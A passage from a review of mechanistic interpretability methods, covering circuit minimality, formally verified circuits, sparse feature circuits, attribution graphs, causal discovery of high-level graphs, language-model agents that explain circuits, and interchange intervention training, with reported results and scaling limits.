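Practical searches settle for weaker forms of minimality. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish four, using a toy network whose output is the xor of six components:

v1 = x2, v2 = v3 = x1, v4 = v5 = x1 xor x2, v6 = 0

The pairs cancel, so the network outputs x2. In the table, deleting a component means leaving it out of the xor.

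| Type of minimality | Requirement | A circuit that meets it |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | at least one component is essential | all six components |
| Locally minimal | no single component can go | v1 to v5 |
| Subset-minimal | no group of components can go | v2 and v4 |
| Cardinally minimal | no other faithful circuit is smaller | v1 |

An ACDC-style sweep that starts with v6 deletes only v6. Removing any one of the other five components either leaves its partner uncancelled or removes x2 itself. The sweep therefore stops with five components when one would be enough, and repeating it does not help.

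Adding components can break a working circuit, as adding v2 to the correct circuit v1 does. Hadad and colleagues prove that if adding components never breaks a working circuit, a single sweep always ends with a subset-minimal circuit. This condition often fails in language models, where adding a negative head to a working circuit can make it worse. But it holds if the circuit must match the network for every replacement in a sufficiently wide range, including mixtures of activations from different inputs.

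Under the same condition, they can also search for the smallest circuit indirectly, by looking for blocking sets. A blocking set is a group of components from which every faithful circuit must include at least one. The smallest collection of components that includes at least one from every blocking set is the smallest faithful circuit. Finding that collection is hard in general, but existing solvers can often do it. If the search has found only some of the blocking sets, the collection's size is a lower limit on the size of the smallest circuit.

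To check whole ranges of inputs, Hadad and colleagues used software that proves properties of neural networks. They placed a copy of the circuit beside the full network, gave both the same input, and asked the software to prove that their outputs could not differ by more than a set amount anywhere near the sampled images. They compared this with a search that checked only the samples:

| Image dataset | Components, sampled search | Components, proved search | Sampled circuits that hold throughout the range | Time per proved circuit |
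|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% | 50 minutes |
| MNIST | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% | 10 minutes |
| GTSRB | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% | 3 minutes |

All the proved circuits hold throughout the range by construction, and they are only slightly larger. The sampled search took less than a second. The networks are small vision models, and the proof software cannot yet handle large language models. The guarantee does not cover inputs outside the chosen range or establish what the components represent.

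### Circuits made of learned features

Heads and neurons are often hard to interpret because one of them can respond to several unrelated things. Marks and colleagues therefore search for circuits among the features of sparse autoencoders, which rewrite an activation as

activation = sum of (strength of feature × direction of feature) + constant + error.

The error is whatever the features do not reproduce. Marks and colleagues treat features and errors as nodes in the low-level graph. They estimate each node's effect with integrated gradients, discard nodes with small effects, and then do the same for the edges.

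"Sparse Feature Circuits" tests this on subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. In circuits made of features, about 100 nodes recovered most of Pythia's performance and about 500 recovered most of Gemma's. In circuits made of neurons, recovering even half took around 1,500 nodes for Pythia and 50,000 for Gemma. Human raters also found the Pythia features easier to interpret than neurons.

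The comparison favors the features, because a single error node contains an entire activation vector. When Marks and colleagues removed the error nodes for the residual stream, performance fell severely, and no number of features fully restored it. Removing only the error nodes for attention and MLP outputs did less harm. They also left the first third of each circuit out of the evaluation, because early features often respond to specific words and the test sentences used different words.

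Circuits small enough for people to read in full capture less of the effect. For sentences such as "The girls that the teacher sees have", the researchers reduced Pythia's circuit to 86 nodes and Gemma's to 223, each with a faithfulness of 0.21. Some features detect whether the subject is singular or plural, others detect the end of the clause between subject and verb, and later ones favour the matching verb. This algorithm is plausible, but the circuit that supports it leaves out about four fifths of the effect.

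An incomplete circuit can still be useful. Marks and colleagues also studied a classifier that was meant to recognise professions but had learned from data in which gender predicted profession perfectly. A person inspected the features in its circuit and removed those related to gender, which made the classifier rely less on gender. This required finding the unwanted features, but not explaining everything the classifier does.

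*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) questions whether learned features are necessary. It uses the model's own neurons as units and changes how the backward pass assigns credit to them. Neurons have no reconstruction error, but someone still has to work out what each one means.

### Replacement models and attribution graphs

A sparse autoencoder describes what an activation contains, but not how an MLP produced it. A transcoder is instead trained to predict the MLP's output from its input, using a few active features. Replacing all the MLPs with transcoders gives a replacement model whose features researchers can trace from layer to layer. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature can write to several later layers, so a signal that persists through the network needs fewer separate features.

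Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, treat replacement models as a separate approach to finding circuits. They count work by Ameisen and colleagues from 2025 among the studies that have found circuits in large language models. The result is an attribution graph, which shows how features influenced one another and the output on a single prompt. Building one takes several steps:

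1. Run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns, its normalisation scales and the output of every MLP.
2. Run the transcoders on the same activations. For each MLP, calculate the error, which is its true output minus the transcoder's prediction.
3. Add the errors back as fixed nodes, and hold the attention patterns and normalisation scales at their recorded values.
4. Calculate how much each active feature, error and input token contributes to each later feature and to the output. With everything else fixed, these contributions simply add up.
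5. Remove the weakest nodes and edges, then group and label the remaining features.

The full graph reproduces the model's output on the prompt exactly, but only because it includes the errors. If an MLP contributes 10 to a logit and its features account for 6 and 2, the error supplies the remaining 2. The match would be exact even if the features supplied nothing, so a better measure is the share of the influence on the output that passes through features, which is 80 per cent in this example. The share shrinks over several layers. If errors supply a tenth of the input to the features at each of five successive steps, only 0.9^5, or about 59 per cent, of the influence runs through features all the way.

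Because the attention patterns are fixed, the graph also cannot show why a head attended to a token, only what it copied from that token to another. In the indirect-object task, the S-inhibition heads work mainly by changing where the name movers attend, so a graph with fixed attention would omit a central part of the mechanism.

An attribution graph is also only a hypothesis about what would happen under intervention. Its errors and attention patterns come from one unaltered run, and they could change if a researcher suppressed a feature in the original model. To test the graph, the researcher therefore has to suppress the feature in the original model and let everything downstream respond. If the output changes as the graph predicts, this supports the proposed route on that prompt. Showing that the same route operates on other prompts requires graphs or interventions for those prompts too.

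## Learning the high-level graph from activations

A circuit search starts from a complete list of nodes and edges, but no such list exists for the high-level graph. Its variables, their values and the arrows between them are all unknown. These unknowns depend on one another, because researchers must decide which activations represent two variables before they can test an arrow between them.

Three labelled variables can form 25 candidate directed acyclic graphs, and five can form 29,281. The order of the network's layers narrows the choice, because earlier layers influence later ones and not the reverse. If each variable has a known place in that order, only 8 graphs remain for three variables and 1,024 for five. Finding those places is the larger problem, because there are 4^96, or about 6 × 10^57, ways to assign each of 96 neurons to one of three variables or to none, even without counting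 variables encoded as directions across neurons.

The trivial graph "return the source's answer" could always reach 100 per cent interchange intervention accuracy, so searching for the graph with the highest accuracy would not help. *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (2025) notes that conclusions about high-level variables learned from data are often non-identifiable. A method that learns the graph must therefore replace the researcher's hypothesis with more general assumptions.

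### What causal discovery assumes

Causal discovery is the branch of statistics that infers arrows from data. Many of its methods look for independence. If two variables become independent once one knows a third, there is probably no direct arrow between them. This inference usually relies on three assumptions:

- **No unmeasured common causes.** Nothing outside the data influences two of the measured variables.
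- **The Markov property.** Once one knows a variable's direct causes, only its own effects carry any further information about it.
- **The faithfulness condition.** Variables are independent only when the graph implies it, never because two influences happen to cancel exactly.

Several graphs may fit the same activations. For example, an arrow from x to y and an arrow from y to x can produce the same correlation. In a network, the order of the layers usually determines the direction.

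In a network, the assumption that there are no unmeasured common causes fails only if the researcher leaves some activations unrecorded. For example, if the data include only neurons, an attention head that feeds two of them is an unmeasured common cause. The Markov property holds almost trivially, since an activation's direct causes determine its value exactly.

But this determinism also breaks the faithfulness condition. Suppose a network computes h = 2x and then y = h + 1. Fixing x also fixes h and y, so h and y count as independent given x. Likewise, x and y are independent given h, and x and h are independent given y. A method that deletes an arrow whenever it finds such an independence could delete every arrow.

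Interventions solve this problem. If x is 1 and a researcher sets h to 10, y becomes 11, and changing x while h stays at 10 has no effect on y. The arrow therefore runs from h to y, and x can affect y only through h.

Redundancy is harder to deal with. If two neurons always hold the same value, researchers cannot tell from ordinary runs whether the output depends on the first, the second or their average. If either neuron alone is enough to produce the output, even intervening on one at a time can miss both arrows to the output. Cancellation is also common in trained networks. Patrawala and colleagues found that later layers partly reverse earlier ones. Even when the cancellation is inexact, a small enough remaining effect looks like independence in a finite sample.

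Intervening on pairs of units helps reveal some of the dependencies between them. Tomaszewski (2026), in *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?*, built a synthetic network in which some units were redundant and others mattered only in combination. A model learned to predict the effects of unseen interventions, and its average error fell from 0.034 to 0.015 as the number of paired interventions rose from 4 to 56. It identified redundant units well but did not reliably identify those that mattered only in combination.

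### Neurons linked through a few factors

*Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, by Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026), is the most direct attempt to learn a high-level graph. They assume that neurons influence one another only through a small number of hidden quantities, called latent factors, which become the variables of the high-level graph. Each arrow from one neuron to another then represents a path through a factor.

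The example table has a row for each of three earlier neurons (a, b, c) and a column for each of three later ones (d, e, f). A 1 means that the row's neuron influences the column's neuron.

| | d | e | f |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| b | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| c | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Two factors account for all seven arrows. Z1 takes its value from a and b and influences d and e, while Z2 takes its value from b and c and influences e and f. In symbols, the table A is the Boolean product of two smaller tables, one (Q) listing which neurons feed each factor and the other (R) listing which neurons each factor feeds:

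A_ij = 1 if, for some factor k, Q_ik = 1 and R_jk = 1.

A table can have several such factorisations. Saulus and colleagues ensure there is only one with the anchor assumption, which requires each factor to have at least one neuron that feeds it and no other factor, and at least one neuron that it alone influences. Here a and d are anchors for Z1, and c and f are anchors for Z2. Because a feeds only Z1, its row lists exactly the neurons that Z1 influences. One can find such rows without knowing the factors, since they are the ones that contain no smaller non-empty row. The row for b contains the rows for both a and c, so b is not an anchor.

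Unlike constructive abstraction, the anchor assumption allows most neurons to contribute to several factors.

If d and f in turn feed a third factor, the high-level graph has arrows from Z1 and Z2 to Z3:

Z3 = F(d(Z1), f(Z2))

Setting d to 5 in the network changes this rule to Z3 = F(5, f(Z2)), so Z3 still responds to Z2 but no longer to Z1. Intervening on one neuron therefore corresponds to changing a factor's rule, not necessarily to fixing its value. With this translation, Saulus and colleagues prove that the graph of factors satisfies the commuting condition for every probability distribution over inputs. This is stronger than Rubenstein and colleagues' original condition, which concerns one distribution.

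### What the data determine

That proof takes the factors as given. Recovering them from data requires the three assumptions of causal discovery and at least two neurons feeding each factor. Under these conditions, an earlier result by Lopez and colleagues implies that only one graph over the neurons fits the data. If there are also anchors, that graph divides into factors in only one way, apart from how the factors are numbered.

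The values of the factors are less certain. Replacing Z1 with any reversible function of Z1 makes no difference to the neurons, provided the rules that use Z1 undo the change. If the rules leading into the factors are linear, or those leading out of them are, the freedom shrinks to a change of scale and a shift. One could then recover 3·Z1 + 2 instead of Z1, but not its cube. (This result also requires the factors to take real values and to have anchors among the neurons they influence.)

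The training procedure searches for the graph and its rules together:

1. Choose the number of factors. For every neuron and factor, learn the probabilities that the neuron feeds the factor, receives from it, or has no link to it.
2. Draw a graph from these probabilities.
3. Calculate each factor from the neurons that feed it, then predict each neuron from the factors that influence it.
4. Compare the predictions with activations from ordinary runs and from runs in which a researcher set some neurons.
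5. Adjust the probabilities and rules to improve the predictions, while requiring that the graph have no cycles, that each factor have its anchors, and that links be few.

The quantity to maximise is the average of

Σ log p(activation of neuron j | its causes in the drawn graph),

where the sum leaves out any neuron whose value the researcher set. For a layered network, a simpler rule replaces the ban on cycles: every neuron that feeds a factor must lie in an earlier layer than every neuron the factor influences.

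Saulus and colleagues also prove that, if the learned rules are smooth enough, better predictions lower the upper bound on how far the learned graph departs from the commuting condition. The causal abstraction error measures a similar departure and might also serve as a search objective.

### Recovering planted factors

They first tested the method on synthetic systems with 16 to 128 variables and 3 to 8 known factors. For each kind of system, they generated five graphs, trained dozens of versions on each, and kept the one that best predicted held-out data. They measured success by matching the learned factors to the true ones and averaging the correlations between them. This score averaged 0.83 over the 13 settings where the theory allows recovery up to scale and shift.

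A correlation of 0.83 is less impressive than it sounds, because mixtures of the right factors also correlate with those factors. The table compares the learned factors with two controls that mix the factors by a random rotation. Here the factors depend non-linearly on the variables, and the variables depend linearly on the factors.

| System | Learned factors | True factors, rotated | Learned factors, rotated |
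|---|---|---|---|
| 16 variables, layered | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| 64 variables, layered | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| 16 variables, not layered | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| 64 variables, not layered | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| 16 variables, not layered, noisy | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| 64 variables, not layered, noisy | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.59 |

The learned factors always beat the controls, but in the third row the margin was smaller than the variation between graphs. Systems without noise did about as well as noisy ones, so determinism did not cause the failure one might have feared. When both sets of rules were non-linear, the linear correlation fell to 0.63, as expected from the theory.

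Interventions made less difference than expected. In a linear system with 64 variables, training on ordinary data alone gave a correlation of 0.83, compared with 0.81 when the data included interventions. This system had planted anchors and met the method's other assumptions, so the result does not show that interventions are unnecessary in a trained network.

### Divisibility by 6

The study's only trained networks are five small ones that decide whether a number below one million is divisible by 6. Each has three hidden layers of 32 neurons and is almost perfectly accurate. A person might check whether the number is even and whether its digits add up to a multiple of 3, then combine the two results.

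For each network, Saulus and colleagues recorded all 96 neurons in 200,000 ordinary runs and in 48,000 runs with one neuron set to a value it had taken on another input. They then learned up to three factors and compared them with properties of the number. The first score in the table is a linear correlation, and the second also detects non-linear relations. Both scores are for the best-matching factor, averaged over the five networks.

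| Property | Linear score | Non-linear score |
|---|---|---|
| Divisible by 2 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Divisible by 3 | 0.06 | 0.32 |
| Divisible by 6 | 0.37 | 0.55 |
| Sum of the digits | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| Control: divisible by 5 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| Control: divisible by 7 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Control: divisible by 11 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

The paper summarises the non-linear scores as 0.72 for the relevant properties and 0.07 for the controls. The individual scores are more informative because they show that only evenness stands out clearly. The score of 0.37 for divisibility by 6 may follow from the score for evenness. Every multiple of 6 is even, so the two properties have a correlation of 0.45, and a factor that scores 0.80 for evenness would be expected to score about 0.80 × 0.45 = 0.36 for divisibility by 6. The non-linear score for divisibility by 3 is above the controls, which is some weaker evidence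 of a second variable.

A low score is hard to interpret because the method may have missed a variable, or the network may use a shortcut that works only up to one million. The control for 5 is also imperfect, since divisibility by 5 depends on the last digit, which the network must use to determine whether a number is even.

The networks may not meet the method's assumptions either. Every neuron in one layer feeds every neuron in the next through a separate weight, and this influence need not pass through three numbers. The input digits are a common cause of all the first-layer neurons but are not among the 96 recorded variables. The layer rule at least prevents this omission from producing false arrows within the first layer.

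The comparison with these properties is also correlational. A natural next test would be to replace the evenness factor in a run on 9 (the base) with its value from a run on 4 (the source). The correct answer for both numbers is no, but the swap should produce a yes if the factor carries evenness and the network combines it with a separate check for divisibility by 3. Saulus and colleagues leave such steering experiments to future work.

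### Building the graph from failed swaps

Another approach starts with an almost empty graph and adds variables where it fails. *Bucketing the Good Apples* demonstrates this on GPT-2 small, trained further to evaluate

answer = (p and q) or r,

where p, q and r each record whether two tokens match or differ. The first graph had no intermediate variable, only the answer. DAS found a site in layer 7 where this graph had an IIA of about 78 per cent.

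The researchers then looked for a large group of inputs in which at least 98 per cent of pairs could be swapped successfully. In that group, "p and q" was nearly always false, while in the remaining inputs it was nearly always true. One would expect this if the site held only r, because swaps between inputs with the same value of "p and q" would always succeed, and other swaps would succeed half of the time. If p, q and r were independent and each true half of the time, IIA would be 81 per cent, close to the observed figure.

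The researchers therefore added "p and q" as a variable. DAS located it almost perfectly at one site and partially at an earlier one, and repeating the analysis at the earlier site revealed p. The procedure recovered the whole formula, but the researchers already knew the formula, and someone still had to recognise what distinguished the groups.

For ordinary text, researchers have taken the variables from sparse autoencoders and learned only the arrows between them. *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning* (Meherab, Mohammad and Feroz, 2026) did this for GPT-2 Medium on three reasoning datasets. Interventions chosen with the learned graph scored 5.7 for the size of their downstream effects, compared with 1.0 for random interventions. This shows that the graph identifies influential features, but not that its individual arrows are correct.

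*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) learns a graph over features of GPT-2 small and assumes that arrows follow the order of computation. Some of the arrows then appear to run from effect to cause when read as relations between concepts. A network may well compute the concept of an effect before the concept of its cause, so these arrows are errors only if the graph is supposed to describe the world.

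### Agents that propose and test hypotheses

Language-model agents can do some of the work of proposing variables. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) gave agents 84 small transformers with known programs, each with its circuit and example inputs and outputs. For each component, the agent observed its activations, proposed a role, then wrote and ran code to test that role by intervention. If the test refuted the role, the agent tried again, up to three times.

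The table shows how often each model identified the general type of a component and the task of the whole circuit. The fourth column gives the task score without the testing stage. The last column comes from a ten-component circuit that Llama-3-8B uses to add three numbers.

| Model | Component type | Task | Task, no testing | Code ran without error | Llama roles correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
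| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 63% | 60% | 52% | 6 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 75% | 65% | 93% | 8 of 10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 83% | 69% | 80% | 1 of 10 |
| Qwen-3-Coder | 67% | 25% | 24% | 62% | not run |

Testing improved every model's task score, but much of the score did not depend on testing, because an agent can often guess the task from the examples. When Khan and colleagues let Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, work without their fixed procedure, it matched the procedure's task score on 31 circuits, although it ran a causal intervention on only 15 and never loaded the network for four. Naming the task is therefore poor evidence that an agent has found the mechanism. Gemini, for example, was best at naming tasks but often mistook signals in Llama that merely correlated with the answer for causes of it.

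GPT-5.4 designed the most sound tests, but nearly half of its code failed to run. Claude's code usually ran, but its tests were often incomplete. Developers have released stronger models since, so these results probably understate what agents can now do.

Published circuits are a less reliable benchmark. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) compared an agent's explanations of six circuits with those of human researchers. Overall, the agent did no better than the same model, Claude Opus 4.1, did when given a fixed set of experimental results to explain in one attempt. The model also showed signs of having memorised at least one of the circuits. Some of the human explanations were doubtful too. Earlier researchers had labelled one head in Pythia-160M a previous-token head, but it gave the previous token the most attention in only 42 per cent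 of cases.

In both studies, the researchers supplied the circuit and the agents described its components in words. Turning these descriptions into a high-level graph would require a rule for each variable and swaps that test the variables together.

### Training a network to have the graph

One can also train the network to fit a chosen graph. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022) call this interchange intervention training in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*. Like DAS, it uses swaps in the graph to produce the labels, but it adjusts the network's weights instead of searching for a rotation. If the loss reaches zero on every pair of inputs, the graph with that one variable is a causal abstraction of the network.

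Their smallest example reports whether two inputs are both true:

h1 = 0.45·x1 + 0.05·x2

h2 = 0.05·x1 + 0.50·x2

answer "true" if h1 + h2 − 1 > 0

This network gives the correct output for all four inputs, but its IIA is 81.25 per cent. Suppose the base is (0, 1), the source is (1, 0), and h1 stands for x1. According to the graph, the output after the swap should be "true", but the network computes 0.45 + 0.50 − 1 = −0.05 and outputs "false". After one training step on this pair, which changes the weights slightly, the same swap gives about 0.13 and IIA rises to 100 per cent.

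The larger experiments show that a model's behaviour alone does not determine its internal structure. After training on extra sentence pairs built from the high-level graph, BERT labelled the relation between two sentences perfectly, but its interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) remained very low. Interchange intervention training at layer 6 or later brought both labelling accuracy and IIA to nearly 100 per cent.

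The right structure can also help a network generalise. In another task, one handwritten digit indicates which of three others to report, and the test images contain digits in positions where they never appeared in training. Accuracy on these images was 0 per cent with ordinary training and 94 per cent with interchange intervention training. The method did less well in a task that involves turning commands into moves on a grid, where the best version produced 26 per cent of action sequences of a new length correctly, and 8 per cent after swaps.

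The original method does not penalise a network for using routes outside the mapped variables. A successor, strict interchange intervention training, does, and the 84 transformers in the agent benchmark were trained with it. The Stanford AI Lab post describes another use, in which a small language model learns to match a larger one both in its ordinary outputs and in its behaviour when activations are swapped. This improved on standard compression methods, but the "graph" was only an alignment between the two networks, so it did not explain how either one works.

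Training can make the graph true of the new network, but it provides no evidence about the original network. The researcher still has to choose the graph.

### How far each approach has scaled

| Approach | Largest trained network | What the researcher supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Latent factors | 96 hidden neurons | number of factors, anchor assumption |
| Adding variables after failed swaps | GPT-2 small, on a logic task | the first variable and the meaning of each group |
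| Arrows between learned features | GPT-2 Medium | the features |
| Agents | Llama-3-8B, ten components | the circuit |
| Interchange intervention training | BERT | the whole graph and its location |

The approaches that have been applied to larger networks generally learn less of the high-level graph. Only the first approach learns the variables, their values and the arrows together, and the largest trained network it has been applied to has fewer neurons than a single layer of GPT-2.

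Scaling this method to language models would take a lot of compute. Saulus and colleagues used 500 runs for each neuron whose value they set. At that rate, the models of two to four billion parameters that Li and Subramani examined would need 115 million to 175 million runs to cover their MLP neurons one at a time. Redundant neurons may require interventions on pairs, and these models have 26 billion to 61 billion pairs. Starting from learned features or a circuit would reduce these numbers but bring back assumptions about which parts of the network matter. The right number of factors for a language model is also unknown, and the theory does not cover cases where the chosen number is wrong.

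None of these studies has learned a complete high-level graph from a large language model's activations and then confirmed it with swaps on new inputs. They also have not shown that such a model's neurons have anchors, or that a few factors carry most of the influence between its layers. Researchers could check both claims on a task with a well-studied circuit, such as the indirect-object sentences, before attempting a behaviour that nobody has explained.
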